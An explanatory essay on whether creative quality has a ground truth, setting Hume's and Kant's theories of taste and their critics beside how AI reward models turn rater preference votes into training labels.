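# Standards of taste and whether creative quality has any ground truth

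## The question and why training a model raises it

A standard of taste is a rule or an authority that could settle a disagreement about whether a work of art is good. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about whether any such standard exists for poems, stories, pictures, music or design. The question is difficult because almost everyone accepts that there is no disputing about tastes but also treats certain verdicts as plainly mistaken. It now matters in practice too, because a company that trains an AI system to write or draw has to decide whose opinion of the results will count.

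The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave both habits their classic statement in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He begins with the case for leaving people to their own tastes. The argument is that an opinion refers to some matter of fact, so only one of a thousand different opinions about a subject can be true. But "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. If a thousand readers feel differently about a poem, none of them is mistaken, since their feelings don't describe the poem. On this view, searching for a thing's real beauty makes no more sense than searching for its real sweetness when it tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another.

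Hume then compares John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, with John Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost*. He thinks that claiming the two had equal genius is as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as Teneriffe. Some readers may well prefer Ogilby, but nobody pays attention to them. Hume adds that people accept the equality of tastes when two works are close in merit and forget it when the works are far apart. This is a problem for the first argument. If feelings cannot err because they refer to nothing, the distance between the works should make no difference. A sceptic can reply that "far apart" only means that nearly everyone agrees, and that people mistake near-unanimity for fact. Hume's example does not refute that reply, but the sceptic still has to explain why nearly everyone agrees.

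### Liking a work and judging it good

Some of the conflict disappears once we separate liking a work from judging it good. Someone who says "I like this" reports her own reaction, while someone who says "this is good" makes a judgment of taste, a claim about the work that other people can accept or reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* argues that if "this piece is beautiful" meant only that the speaker had felt pleasure on hearing it, the remark would be useless as a recommendation, because it wouldn't indicate whether the piece could please anyone else. Hume made a similar point about morals. Someone who calls another man's conduct vicious expects his audience to agree, so he "speaks another language" from someone who only voices his own feelings.

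Liking a work is different from judging it to be good. A reader can love a thriller that she thinks is badly written, or admire an epic that she never wants to open again. Hume accepts that many differences in favourites are blameless. A reader may prefer the Roman love poet Ovid at twenty, the more reflective Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty, because people choose authors as they choose friends, by similarity of temperament. No standard can decide between such preferences, or needs to. But Hume thinks a critic who enjoys only one kind of writing is wrong to condemn all the others.

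So the proverb about tastes holds for liking. Whether it also holds for judgments of taste depends on whether those judgments can be right or wrong.

### Three questions inside "ground truth"

Engineers who test a model need correct answers to score it against, and they call those answers the ground truth. For a poem, the term covers three separate questions. The first is whether any fact about the poem's quality holds independently of the ratings people use to estimate it, which is ground truth in the strict sense. The second is whether anyone can discover that fact. A poem that burned before anyone but its author had read it may have been great, but nobody can now find out. The third is what label the poem should have in a training set. Even people who think there is no fact about its quality have to answer this question, because a training program cannot learn from a missing label.

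Researchers often answer the last question without addressing the first. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that open-ended stories lack ground truths. They then train models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit, and their best ones agree with human preferences 78% of the time. This result is consistent with their premise because it measures agreement with people. Disagreement on the other 22% doesn't necessarily mean that the models misjudged the stories' quality. When readers split 60-40 over a pair of stories, no program can correctly predict an unknown reader's vote more than 60% of the time.

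Quality labels can also hide whose judgment they record. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five datasets. In one, an expert's edit of a machine-written paragraph counts as better than the draft. In another, which supplies 1,959 of the judgments, the better text is the one a crowd of ordinary users picked. The benchmark uses both as labels for quality, so a model trained on both learns a mix of expert and popular judgment.

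How a researcher handles conflicting labels depends on why she thinks they conflict. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) contrasts an objective model, in which each label is a noisy measurement of an underlying truth, with a subjective one, in which each label is a valid judgment and people differ. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) draws a similar line between noise, which is unwanted variation that hides the true label, and signal, which is disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience. Averaging labels makes sense when the disagreement is noise, but when it is signal, the average may be an opinion that nobody holds.

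### What quality might consist in

Philosophers have given three main accounts of what would make Milton better than Ogilby. The first, which was Hume's, is the verdict of qualified judges. On this view, Milton is better because readers with practised and unprejudiced taste agree in preferring him. The second is the response of actual audiences. Milton would then be better because he gives more readers more of what they want from a poem, and if the public came to prefer Ogilby, Ogilby would be the better poet. The third is the work's own properties, such as the unity of its design or the control of its verse. Approval from critics or the public would then be only evidence of quality, and everyone could be wrong at once.

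Two challenges apply to all of these. A relativist holds that a work is good only relative to a judge's standards, so someone with different standards can rank Ogilby above Milton without being mistaken. On the sociological account, Milton ranks high because schools, publishers and critics gave him that rank, and people have a taste for him because it displays their education and class. The relativist can grant that each judge's verdict is about the poem, but on the sociological account it may be mostly about the judge's place in society, even if he believes he is judging the poem.

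### Work that a machine can check, and work that it cannot

A developer who trains a model to write programs can run each program against a set of tests. For arithmetic, she can compare the model's answer with the known one. For a formal proof, she can use a proof checker to verify each line, and a valid proof remains valid even if most raters dislike it. In these cases, the three questions about ground truth are easy to answer because there is a fact, the check finds it or comes close, and the result becomes the label.

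A poem has no comparable check. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. He says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues make the more careful claim that writing lacks "verifiable rewards". The difference matters because there may be a fact even when nobody can check it, as with the burned poem.

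Many tasks also combine qualities that can be checked with qualities that can't. A program can confirm that a sonnet has fourteen lines, and Lambert describes training pairs in which code checks whether a description of the ocean is in lower case, as the prompt required. Software tests can miss faults, but a programmer who suspects one can write another test, and her critics will have to accept the result. Two mathematicians who agree that a proof is valid but disagree about whether it is elegant have no such test, and are in the same position as readers who disagree about Ogilby and Milton. Some developers try to get closer to a check by giving the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, but somebody still has to decide whether the poem meets them.

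### How a reward model learns from votes

Without a check, developers mostly rely on comparison. As Lambert points out, people can say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

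The step from choices to numbers usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward rA and response B has reward rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB))).

Equal rewards give each response an even chance of being preferred, and a larger gap makes the outcome more certain. Because predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten to every reward would change none of them. So no level of reward marks a poem as good, and a reward model can rank a set of bad poems without any sign that all of them are bad. The usual rating task makes this worse because, as Chakrabarty and colleagues note, raters cannot answer "neither".

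Now suppose that a hundred raters each compare poems A and B once, and sixty choose A. Fitting means finding the gap that makes these votes most probable, which is the gap where P(A beats B) is 0.6. Solving the formula for the gap gives rA - rB = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The fit uses only the counts, sixty and forty, which very different groups of people could have produced.

| What the raters are like | Share choosing A | Fitted reward gap | How often one rater, asked twice, gives different answers |
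|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers and picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | 48% |
| 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B | 60% | 0.41 | 0% |
| 20% always prefer A and 80% see no difference and toss a coin | 60% | 0.41 | 40% |

In the first row, voters share one weak preference, plus noise. In the second, they have two settled tastes and there is no noise. In the third, they are mostly indifferent, but the two-button form makes them choose. The reward model receives the same signal in all three cases, and collecting a million votes instead of a hundred would only make the 0.41 estimate more precise.

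*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a vote split alone cannot show how much of the disagreement between raters is lasting. It measures lasting disagreement on a scale from 0, where raters all have the same underlying leanings, to 1, where the population divides exactly in half and no one ever changes their answer. A 60-40 vote fits any value from 0 to 0.96. Asking each person the same question twice narrows this down, because the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with herself, is exactly half of the lasting disagreement. Letting raters abstain also helps identify those who would otherwise answer at random. The proof assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of her first, given her taste, and the paper tests the method only on synthetic data. A real reader who remembers the poem may repeat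 her answer to be consistent, which would make an uncertain preference look like a firm one.

Chidambaram and colleagues found that offering raters three responses also solves the problem. Suppose half the raters want ornate prose and the other half want plain prose just as strongly. The vote on every pair will be 50-50, as it would if nobody cared. If raters instead choose the best of three texts, one of them moderately ornate, those who don't care will pick the moderate text a third of the time, while the divided raters will mostly pick one of the extremes. Under a simple model of preference, and with enough variety in the texts, one such choice from each of a very large number of raters is enough to recover the mix of tastes.

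The ambiguity of 0.41 would matter less if the trained model wrote like A 60% of the time and like B the rest. Whether it does depends on β, the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model. In the standard set-up, the ideal trained model multiplies its original odds of writing A rather than B by exp(0.41/β). If the odds started even and β is 1, the result is 60-40. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model writes like A 98% of the time. That is reasonable if people share a weak leaning toward A and the data is very noisy. But if the forty really do prefer B, the kind of writing they like almost disappears from the model's output.

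Training a reward model on votes also discards how strongly raters feel. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the votes but is not given to the reward model. They proved that the fitted rewards then rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often each beats the others on average. Sixty people who find poem A slightly smoother therefore outvote forty who think poem B is the best they have read all year.

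In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large preference datasets and found that raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, mostly because they wanted different things and seldom because someone had made a mistake. In samples of these disagreements, aesthetic taste was a cause in 14% and 22% of cases respectively, including one about a recipe for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Most of the requests were not literary, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often raters would disagree about poems or stories. Standard reward models scored the two responses in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which raters agreed, even when trained on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice.

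Better data collection can fix much of this. It can show, for instance, that forty raters in a hundred firmly prefer B, but not whether those forty have different taste from the rest, have worse taste, or are the only people in the sample who have read much poetry. Hume thought that true judges are rare even in the most polished ages. If he was right, a vote among ordinary readers may go against the people whose verdict sets the standard.

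## Hume's view that qualified judges set the standard

Hume maintains throughout that a feeling cannot be true or false, but he concludes that a few people have better taste than the rest and that their joint verdict is the standard of beauty. He connects the two claims by comparing beauty to colour. Hume thought that colour is not really in objects and called it "merely a phantasm of the senses". We still treat the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight as the true one, and we don't rely on a man with jaundice to judge it. Hume proposes to treat beauty in the same way, with a sound mind in good conditions taking the place of the healthy eye.

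### From feeling to a standard

The comparison works only if sound minds respond alike. Hume's evidence that they do is Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased Paris and London in 1757. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a time, but foreigners and later generations see his faults. Admiration for a good poet spreads as his rivals' envy fades. Philosophers now call this the test of time, although Hume doesn't use the phrase. He infers from such lasting admiration that some qualities please people because of how the human mind works.

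The rules of art come from the same kind of observation. They are generalisations about what has pleased people, so evidence about what pleases people can overturn them. The Italian poet Ariosto mixes the comic with the serious and keeps interrupting his own stories. Hume thinks readers enjoy him for his clarity and invention, despite these habits. But if readers did enjoy the interruptions, the interruptions would not be faults, and critics would have to give up the rule against them.

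Hume thinks people disagree so much because most of them, like the man with jaundice, have something impairing their judgment. Sometimes the problem is temporary, because a reader is upset or isn't paying attention. More often she lacks one of the five things a true judge needs.

The most important trait of Hume's judge is delicacy of taste, the ability to notice small qualities in a work and respond to them even when they are mixed with many others. Practice improves it. A newcomer to a kind of poetry has only a vague feeling about the whole poem, while an experienced reader can tell which parts succeed. Hume also wants judges to read the same work more than once, because some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Comparison matters because even the crudest painting has some brightness of colour, and a person who has seen nothing better will admire it. Freedom from prejudice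 means setting aside friendship and rivalry, and judging the work from the position of the audience the artist made it for. A modern critic of an ancient speech has to consider how it sounded to the crowd that heard it. Finally, a judge needs good sense to keep a long work in mind, see how its parts fit its purpose, and tell whether its characters reason and act as such people would.

For Hume, the joint verdict of people with all five traits is the "true standard of taste and beauty". He can therefore say that the reader who prefers Ogilby to Milton does so because of some defect, perhaps that she has read very little epic poetry, without calling her feeling false. But he needs evidence of the defect besides her preference for Ogilby, or he has merely restated his disagreement with her.

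### The key in the wine cask

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted a cask of wine with a fine reputation. One said it was good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other also approved but tasted iron. Everyone laughed at them, but when the cask was emptied, there was an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

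The story shows that a few people can detect something real that everyone else misses, and that people with poor palates can confirm it. Hume adds that the kinsmen's taste was just as delicate before anyone found the key, and that the discovery only made their delicacy easier to prove. So delicacy isn't the same as agreeing with the majority. Each kinsman also missed what the other had tasted, which is some reason to want a joint verdict, although Hume doesn't draw that lesson.

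The key does not prove that leather and iron made the wine worse. A third drinker might have tasted the iron and liked it. In *Not Circular*, a defence of Hume's argument, Windsor (2023) says that nothing in the story connects the taste of leather and iron with a judgment of the wine's quality. He also points out that works of art rarely contain their qualities in the way that the cask contained the key. A trained musician hears an octave where there are only separate sounds, because her imagination puts them together. A judgment about a poem can't be confirmed by finding an object inside it.

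In place of the key, Hume uses a rule of art that the other person already accepts. Suppose a reader agrees that mixed metaphors spoil several bad poems. A critic then shows him a less obvious mixed metaphor in a poem he has been praising. By his own standard, the reader has missed a blemish, and Hume thinks he must now admit that his taste lacks delicacy. This argument supplies the connection that the wine story lacks, since the reader already dislikes the quality when there is enough of it. But the argument has no force against someone who enjoys mixed metaphors in any quantity.

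### Whether the argument is circular

Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle since at least 1938. The philosopher Peter Kivy gave the charge its best-known form in 1967, in three steps that Windsor quotes:

1. Good works of art are the ones that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are the ones who have the five traits.
3. Critics who have the five traits are the ones who approve good works.

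If the third step is our only way to recognise the traits, we have to know which works are good before we can identify the critics who are supposed to tell us. Any group of friends who praised the same bad poems could then certify one another as true judges.

Kivy tried to break the circle by showing that we can recognise some of the traits without knowing which works are good. Windsor agrees with the strategy but divides the traits differently.

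| Trait | Kivy: can we recognise it without first knowing which works are good? | Windsor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Good sense | Yes | Yes, because we can check a person's reasoning against facts |
| Freedom from prejudice | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Practice | No | Yes, because it requires many works, not only good ones |
| Comparison | No | Yes, and a critic needs bad works too |
| Delicacy | Yes, because emotionally sensitive people are likely to have it | No, we have to look at a person's judgments of art |

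The disagreement about delicacy is the important one, because the other traits are of little use without it. Kivy relied on Hume's remark that delicacy of taste closely resembles "delicacy of passion", a strong emotional response to the events of life. Windsor replies that Hume recommended cultivating taste as a relief for people who suffer from delicate passions, which he would hardly have done if he thought they were likely to have delicate taste already. Delicacy of taste also differs in kind from delicacy of passion, because it involves noticing what others miss rather than reacting strongly to events that everyone notices.

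Jeffrey Wieand defended Hume another way in 1984. He argued that the circle concerns only our knowledge: even if we had no good way to identify the true judges, they might still exist, and their verdicts might still make some works beautiful and others ugly. Windsor accepts the distinction but objects that a standard nobody can locate is useless in practice, and that Wieand's defence leaves us with no reason to believe there is one. The second objection is especially serious for Hume, who held that an idea means something only if we can trace it back to experience.

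Windsor's own solution identifies true judges without relying on any true judge's verdict. It starts with the test of time. People can observe which works have pleased readers in many countries over many centuries without asking who the good critics are. From those works they can derive rules about what pleases and displeases, and then use the rules to test a person's delicacy, as in the case of the mixed metaphor. Someone who passes and has the other four traits is qualified to judge works too new to have been through the test of time.

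This also explains why Hume wants judges as well as rules. Windsor's example is Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which a disciple stretches out his arms and the hand farther from the viewer is too large. Noticing the error is evidence of a good eye, but it is little help in deciding how good the painting is. Rules identify particular merits and faults, and a judge has to weigh them together. She also has to know when a rule applies, since a misproportioned hand may be a fault in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one.

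Windsor has shown that the argument need not be circular, but only by making it depend entirely on the test of time. Caravaggio is an awkward case for that test too, because he was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and anyone who had applied it in 1800 would have failed him. Art historians often blame his decline on attacks by a rival painter, Giovanni Baglione, and credit his return to a critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration as long as it becomes general and lasts. That is reasonable if the public could have rejected Longhi's opinion, but less reassuring if critics also influence which paintings museums hang and which poems schools teach, because the public is then choosing from what critics have already selected.

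### The regress that remains

Kivy noticed a further problem that would remain even if he had broken the circle. Terms such as "good sense" and "delicate" are used both to describe a person and to express approval of her. If a reader winces whenever a novelist repeats a word, her admirers may call her delicate and her friends may call her fussy, even if they agree completely about what she notices. Calling her delicate means saying that she is right to respond as she does. If we need qualified judges to decide whether she is right, we also need a way to decide who is qualified to judge her, and the same question arises about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent commentators tend to follow Kivy in seeing this regress, not the circle, as the difficulty.

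Hume anticipated part of this problem. He calls the question of where to find such critics "embarrassing" and divides it in two. Whether a particular person has good sense and a delicate imagination is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. All mankind, he says, will agree that such a person's character is valuable. He therefore stops the regress by appealing a second time to what everyone feels.

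Windsor doubts that everyone agrees. People may best appreciate some kinds of dance music when they are too drunk to have much good sense. The American critic Clement Greenberg was famous for reaching his verdict on a painting without studying it first. Víctor Durà-Vilà has argued that judges sometimes also need courage to champion works against a prevailing prejudice. The best judge of a work may be someone who shares its author's outlook and likes that kind of work, although Hume tells critics to put such personal attachments aside.

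Windsor therefore suggests replacing the single standard with many "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own principles and its own kind of qualified judge. This requires much less agreement but settles fewer disputes. Judges from different worlds would have no common standard for ranking a baroque painting against a dance track. Someone must also decide where one world ends and the next begins, or Ogilby's admirers could claim a world of their own.

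Hume does not need universal agreement, however. Two people who disagree about a poem will usually accept that an attentive reader who knows many poems is a better judge than a distracted one who knows none. If people agree about judges more often than they agree about poems, moving the argument from poems to judges makes some progress. That is enough for the modest conclusion Hume says he needs, that not everyone's taste is "upon an equal footing". It won't decide between two attentive, well-read people who value different things in a critic.

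### Disagreements without fault

Hume accepts that some disagreements will survive among qualified judges. One cause is temperament, which changes with age. His example is a reader whose favorite author changes from Ovid to Horace to Tacitus. Temperament also explains why some people forgive twenty absurdities for one elevated line while others cannot forget a single blemish. The other cause is the customs of a judge's own time and country. A modern reader needs some effort to enjoy scenes in which princesses carry water from the spring. Hume thinks these differences affect how much praise a work receives but do not erase the boundary between good and bad. Judges of different ages may rank Ovid and Horace differently and still agree that both are better than Ogilby.

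Hume's examples cause trouble for the test of time. He says that the Roman playwright Terence has an "undisputed empire over the minds of men", but a few pages later he says that French and English audiences don't enjoy Terence's *Andria*, because the lady at the centre of the plot never comes on stage. He explains that a common audience can't allow for ancient manners the way a man of learning can. If so, Terence's long reputation is evidence of what educated readers like, but weak evidence of what people in general like. Windsor needs the approval of people in general if the test is to be independent of the judges.

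Hume thinks nobody should object to an old portrait because the sitter wears a ruff, but he does not extend this tolerance to morals. When a poet describes vicious conduct without condemning it, Hume counts this as a real fault in the poem, and he finds it even in Homer. He excuses the poet because of the age he lived in, but refuses to share the feelings the poem is meant to arouse. This is hard to reconcile with his instruction to adopt the position of the original audience, who presumably did share those feelings.

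In practice, innocent differences in taste are also hard to tell from prejudice. One critic of fifty may find love poetry boring because of his age, and another because he despises the young poets who write it. Hume would excuse the first and disqualify the second, though their reviews might be identical.

### Real judges or ideal ones

The philosopher of art Malcolm Budd wrote in 1995 of Hume's "blithe optimism" that true judges would respond alike. Budd saw no reason why two people with all five of Hume's traits should feel the same about a work. James Shelley replied in 2013 that true judges never disagree. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), a philosophy blog post about their dispute, largely sides with Shelley but finds his claim extreme. Its example is a superb film critic who thinks *Citizen Kane* is overblown melodrama. She has seen it several times in different circumstances, so one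 bad evening cannot explain her opinion. Her disagreement would be our only evidence that her taste has some hidden defect.

Shelley can say this because he takes Hume's judges to be ideal. They are perfect evaluators, so any disagreement would show that one of them fell short. Timothy Costelloe shares this reading, while Paul Guyer, Stephanie Ross, Elisa Galgut and Durà-Vilà have challenged it. Hume's text has some support for each side. Hume asks the critic to forget his "individual being" if possible, and perhaps no living person can do that completely. But he also says that people of delicate taste, though rare, are easy to recognise in society, and that they win others over to the works they admire. Only real people could do this, which favours Ross's view that Hume had actual critics in mind.

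Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares qualified critics to judges in a common-law system, where past decisions guide later ones. The comparison explains how fallible people could produce a standard together over time. It also brings back the worry about circularity, because Galgut holds that the critics' verdicts largely constitute the rules of art. Windsor objects that we cannot then use those rules to identify the qualified critics.

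If Hume's judges are ideal, they agree by definition, but we can't consult them about an actual poem. If they are real critics, we need experiments to find out how far they agree. Both readings leave open whether the judges' approval makes a work good or only indicates that it is.

### Why anyone should care what true judges prefer

Suppose Hume has solved all these problems, and we know who the true judges are and what they like. A man who enjoys thrillers and is bored by Proust could still ask why he should try to like what the judges like when he is already enjoying himself. In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard. The man can ask this without claiming that thrillers are better than Proust.

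Levinson's answer starts from works that have passed the test of time, which he thinks have lasted because they can give people unusually rewarding experiences. An ideal critic can fully appreciate these masterpieces, and so knows what they offer and what lesser works offer. When ideal critics prefer one work to another, that is evidence that it offers more. Riggle (2013) sums up the view in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, saying that a work's value consists in its capacity to give ideal critics experiences worth having for their own sake. The thriller reader therefore has his own reason to listen to these critics, since he may be missing something he would enjoy more. Hume offers some support when he says that many people with weak taste can relish a fine passage once someone points it out.

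One difficulty is that training may change what a critic can enjoy. Hume says that greatly inferior work gives pain to a person used to the best. If so, a critic who compares Proust with a thriller may no longer feel what the thriller gives its fans. He can report that he now prefers Proust, but not that the change left him better off overall. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that our character and life history affect how we respond to art, and that refining our taste may also change our character. We are therefore unlikely to know how an ideal version of ourselves would respond to a given work. A thriller reader may know how years of study changed other people's taste, but not how they would change his own.

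Levinson himself later raised another worry, that people who perfect their taste will lose what is distinctive about it if all ideal critics prefer the same works. Alexander Nehamas calls a world in which everyone loves the same things a nightmare. Levinson replied that ideal critics would still differ in the works they used to love, in their choices among equally good works, and in how they experience the works they all admire. Riggle objected that a person's past tastes are not part of his present taste. He also doubted that passing choices between equally good works amount to a distinctive taste, or that critics who agree about so many works could experience them very differently. In *Discussion*, a short reply, Levinson (2013) conceded some weaknesses in his proposals and agreed that the problem might be less serious than it first seemed.

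Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, thinks that the real loss in training ourselves to appreciate everything of value would be weaker attachment to particular works. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and the band Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. Oliver doesn't mind that thousands of people share his taste, but he fears that this training would weaken his love for the few works that matter most to him. Beauty also doesn't always make people want more of it elsewhere. The painter Charles Burchfield wrote that the landscape around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he did not envy the Italians their skies.

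A defender of Levinson might reply that an ideal critic can have favourites and still appreciate everything else. Riggle considers this the most promising answer but remains sceptical. He doubts that anyone could love Proust, death metal and bubblegum pop together, and he suspects that a person who sets aside his attachments also loses something essential to appreciation. He admits these arguments are not conclusive. They also concern how to live, and Riggle allows that a critic who specialises in one art form might still serve as a standard of merit within it. Oliver could therefore believe the critics who tell him Mozart is better than Radiohead and still have good reason to keep listening to Radiohead.

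## Kant's view that judgments of beauty claim everyone's agreement without a rule

In his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that anyone who sincerely calls a thing beautiful claims to speak for everybody. She has no rule to prove that she is right, and she doesn't need to find out whether anyone agrees. Kant had to explain how someone could demand everyone else's agreement based only on her own pleasure.

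### The agreeable and the beautiful

Kant distinguishes the agreeable from the beautiful. Agreeable things please the senses, and each person who calls something agreeable speaks only for himself. If a man says that Canary wine is pleasant, Kant thinks he won't mind a friend telling him to say that it is pleasant *to him*. But Kant thinks it would be laughable for the man to call a building, a concert or a poem "beautiful for me". He shouldn't call a poem beautiful if it merely pleases him, because when he uses the word he requires other people to share his pleasure, and he thinks they lack taste if they don't. Kant therefore separates liking a work from judging it good more sharply than Hume did, because he thinks the two involve different kinds of pleasure.

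Kant describes judgments of taste under four headings, which he calls moments. The first is that the pleasure is disinterested, meaning that it doesn't depend on wanting the object or caring whether it exists. A man asked whether a palace is beautiful might denounce the vanity of rulers who waste their people's labour on such things, or say that on a desert island he wouldn't bother to wish for a palace if he had a comfortable hut. Kant would grant all this, but it only shows whether the man is glad that the palace exists. To judge its beauty, the man has to ask whether he takes pleasure in simply contemplating it.

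The second moment is universality without a concept. If the man finds no appetite or ambition of his own behind his pleasure, he concludes that it comes from something he shares with everyone. But he can't prove this by classifying the object. We can show that a leaf is green by applying the concept *green* to it, whereas no description of a poem logically implies that the poem is beautiful. Kant treats even "all tulips are beautiful" as a generalisation from judgments of taste rather than a judgment of taste itself, and each of those judgments required somebody to look at a particular tulip.

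Failing to find a private reason for my pleasure is weak evidence that there is none. A reader may believe he admires a poem's form when he is enjoying its flattery of his country. Kant admits that people often make such mistakes. He can therefore say that some judgments of taste are wrong, but a reader has to detect the mistake by examining his own motives, which are easy to misread.

Kant calls the third moment purposiveness without a purpose. A beautiful thing looks as if someone had arranged it, but the person judging it does not have a purpose for it in mind. Kant imagines a patch of grass in a forest, ringed by trees. A walker can notice the order without supposing that anyone meant the place for country dances. Similarly, a botanist knows that a flower is a plant's reproductive organ but ignores this when judging its beauty.

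Kant distinguishes free beauty, such as that of flowers, seashells, wallpaper patterns and music without words, from dependent beauty, which involves an idea of what the object ought to be. For example, decoration that would please the eye elsewhere may be wrong for a church. Kant thought this distinction could settle many disputes, since one person may be judging a building as a shape and another as a church, and both can be right. But readers usually judge a sonnet as a sonnet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, there are reasons to think that most judgments about art are not pure judgments of beauty in Kant's sense. His main argument therefore applies better to seashells than to poems such as *Paradise Lost*.

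The last moment is necessity. Someone who calls a tulip beautiful claims that everyone *ought* to find it beautiful. Kant calls this necessity "exemplary" because the judgment serves as an example of a rule that nobody can state.

### A demand and a prediction

Hume starts with what has actually pleased people, so he would lose his best evidence if readers everywhere became bored with Homer. Kant denies that a judgment of taste is a prediction that others will agree. He mentions the agreement of all ages and peoples, but he calls it a weak sign, hardly enough to make it probable that a taste comes from something common to all human beings. He adds that we can learn from psychology how people judge, but not how they ought to.

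Scholars disagree about how to interpret this "ought". Paul Guyer reads it as a prediction that, under ideal circumstances, everyone would share the speaker's pleasure. Kenneth Rogerson thinks it is a moral demand to appreciate the object's beauty. Others, including Henry Allison and Hannah Ginsborg, take it to be a real demand but not a moral one. Richard Moran sees Kant as leaning toward a stronger view, that a beautiful thing deserves attention and people are obliged to go and look at it, not merely to agree if they happen to see it.

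Guyer's reading brings Kant close to Hume, whose true judges are also people in favourable conditions. The reading is hard to reconcile with Kant's repeated statements that others ought to agree, but it makes his theory easier to test. If attentive people with no stake in a poem kept disagreeing about it, their disagreement would cast doubt on a prediction that people would agree under ideal conditions. It would not refute a demand for agreement, since people often fail to do what they ought, and universal agreement wouldn't show that the demand was justified either.

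### Free play

Kant uses his theory of perception to justify the demand for everyone's agreement. He thought that the imagination assembles what the senses deliver, using concepts from the understanding as rules. When a woman sees a green square, her imagination organises colours and edges under the concepts *green* and *square*. When she sees something beautiful, the two faculties cooperate as they do in ordinary perception, but no particular concept directs them. Kant calls this cooperation the free play of imagination and understanding. She feels it as pleasure, and Kant says we linger over beautiful things because the activity keeps itself going. Some commentators give the example of a viewer who relates the parts of an abstract painting to one another and sees an order she can't put into concepts.

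Kant thought the key to his theory of taste was whether the pleasure or the judging comes first. If the pleasure came first, it would be like the pleasure of wine, and nobody could demand it of others. He concluded that the judging must come first and cause the pleasure. Yet he also said that the judgment of taste is based on pleasure, which seems to put the pleasure first.

Guyer solves this by distinguishing two acts: the free play produces a pleasure, and the person then reflects on that pleasure and concludes that everyone should share it. Ginsborg thinks there is only one act, because to feel the pleasure is already to take one's state of mind as the one everyone ought to have. Guyer's version is easier to imagine, but it conflicts with a passage in Kant that Guyer proposes to disregard. Allison finds Ginsborg's self-referring judgment implausible.

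### The deduction

Kant uses the legal term "deduction" for his proof that we have a right to demand agreement. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People can share knowledge. Someone who sees that a thing is green and square may demand that others agree.
2. They could not share knowledge unless they also shared the mental powers that knowledge requires, including the ability of imagination and understanding to work together.
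3. Pleasure in beauty comes from the same two powers working together, with no private desire and no particular concept involved.
4. A person who feels this pleasure may therefore demand it of everyone who perceives the object.

The usual objection is a dilemma. If free play occurs whenever anyone perceives anything, then everyone is capable of it, but every object should seem beautiful. If free play requires more than ordinary perception does, then not every object has to seem beautiful, but the argument has a gap, because people who share everything needed to see a green square may not share whatever else free play requires.

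Most defenders accept that free play needs something more and try to supply it. Karl Ameriks argues that beauty is objective in the way colour is, so we can demand agreement about it as we do about green. Ginsborg replies that if beauty were that kind of property, we could call a thing beautiful on hearsay, which Kant doesn't allow. Allison thinks Kant only wanted to prove that demands for agreement can be legitimate in general, not that any particular one is. Anthony Savile and Andrew Chignell consider this inadequate. Allison's version is easier to defend, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether she may demand agreement about a particular poem, since an admirer of Ogilby could cite it as well as an admirer of Milton.

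A few commentators accept the other half of the dilemma. Theodore Gracyk argues that, for Kant, every object can be judged beautiful. This removes the contradiction, but calling a poem beautiful would then not distinguish it from any other poem.

An earlier version of Kant's argument suggests a better reply. It relies on what he calls a common sense, a shared way of judging by feeling. Kant says there that imagination and understanding combine in different proportions for different objects, and that one proportion suits both faculties best. An ordinary object might then engage them well enough for us to recognise it, while a beautiful one engages them in that best proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars find this version more successful than the official one.

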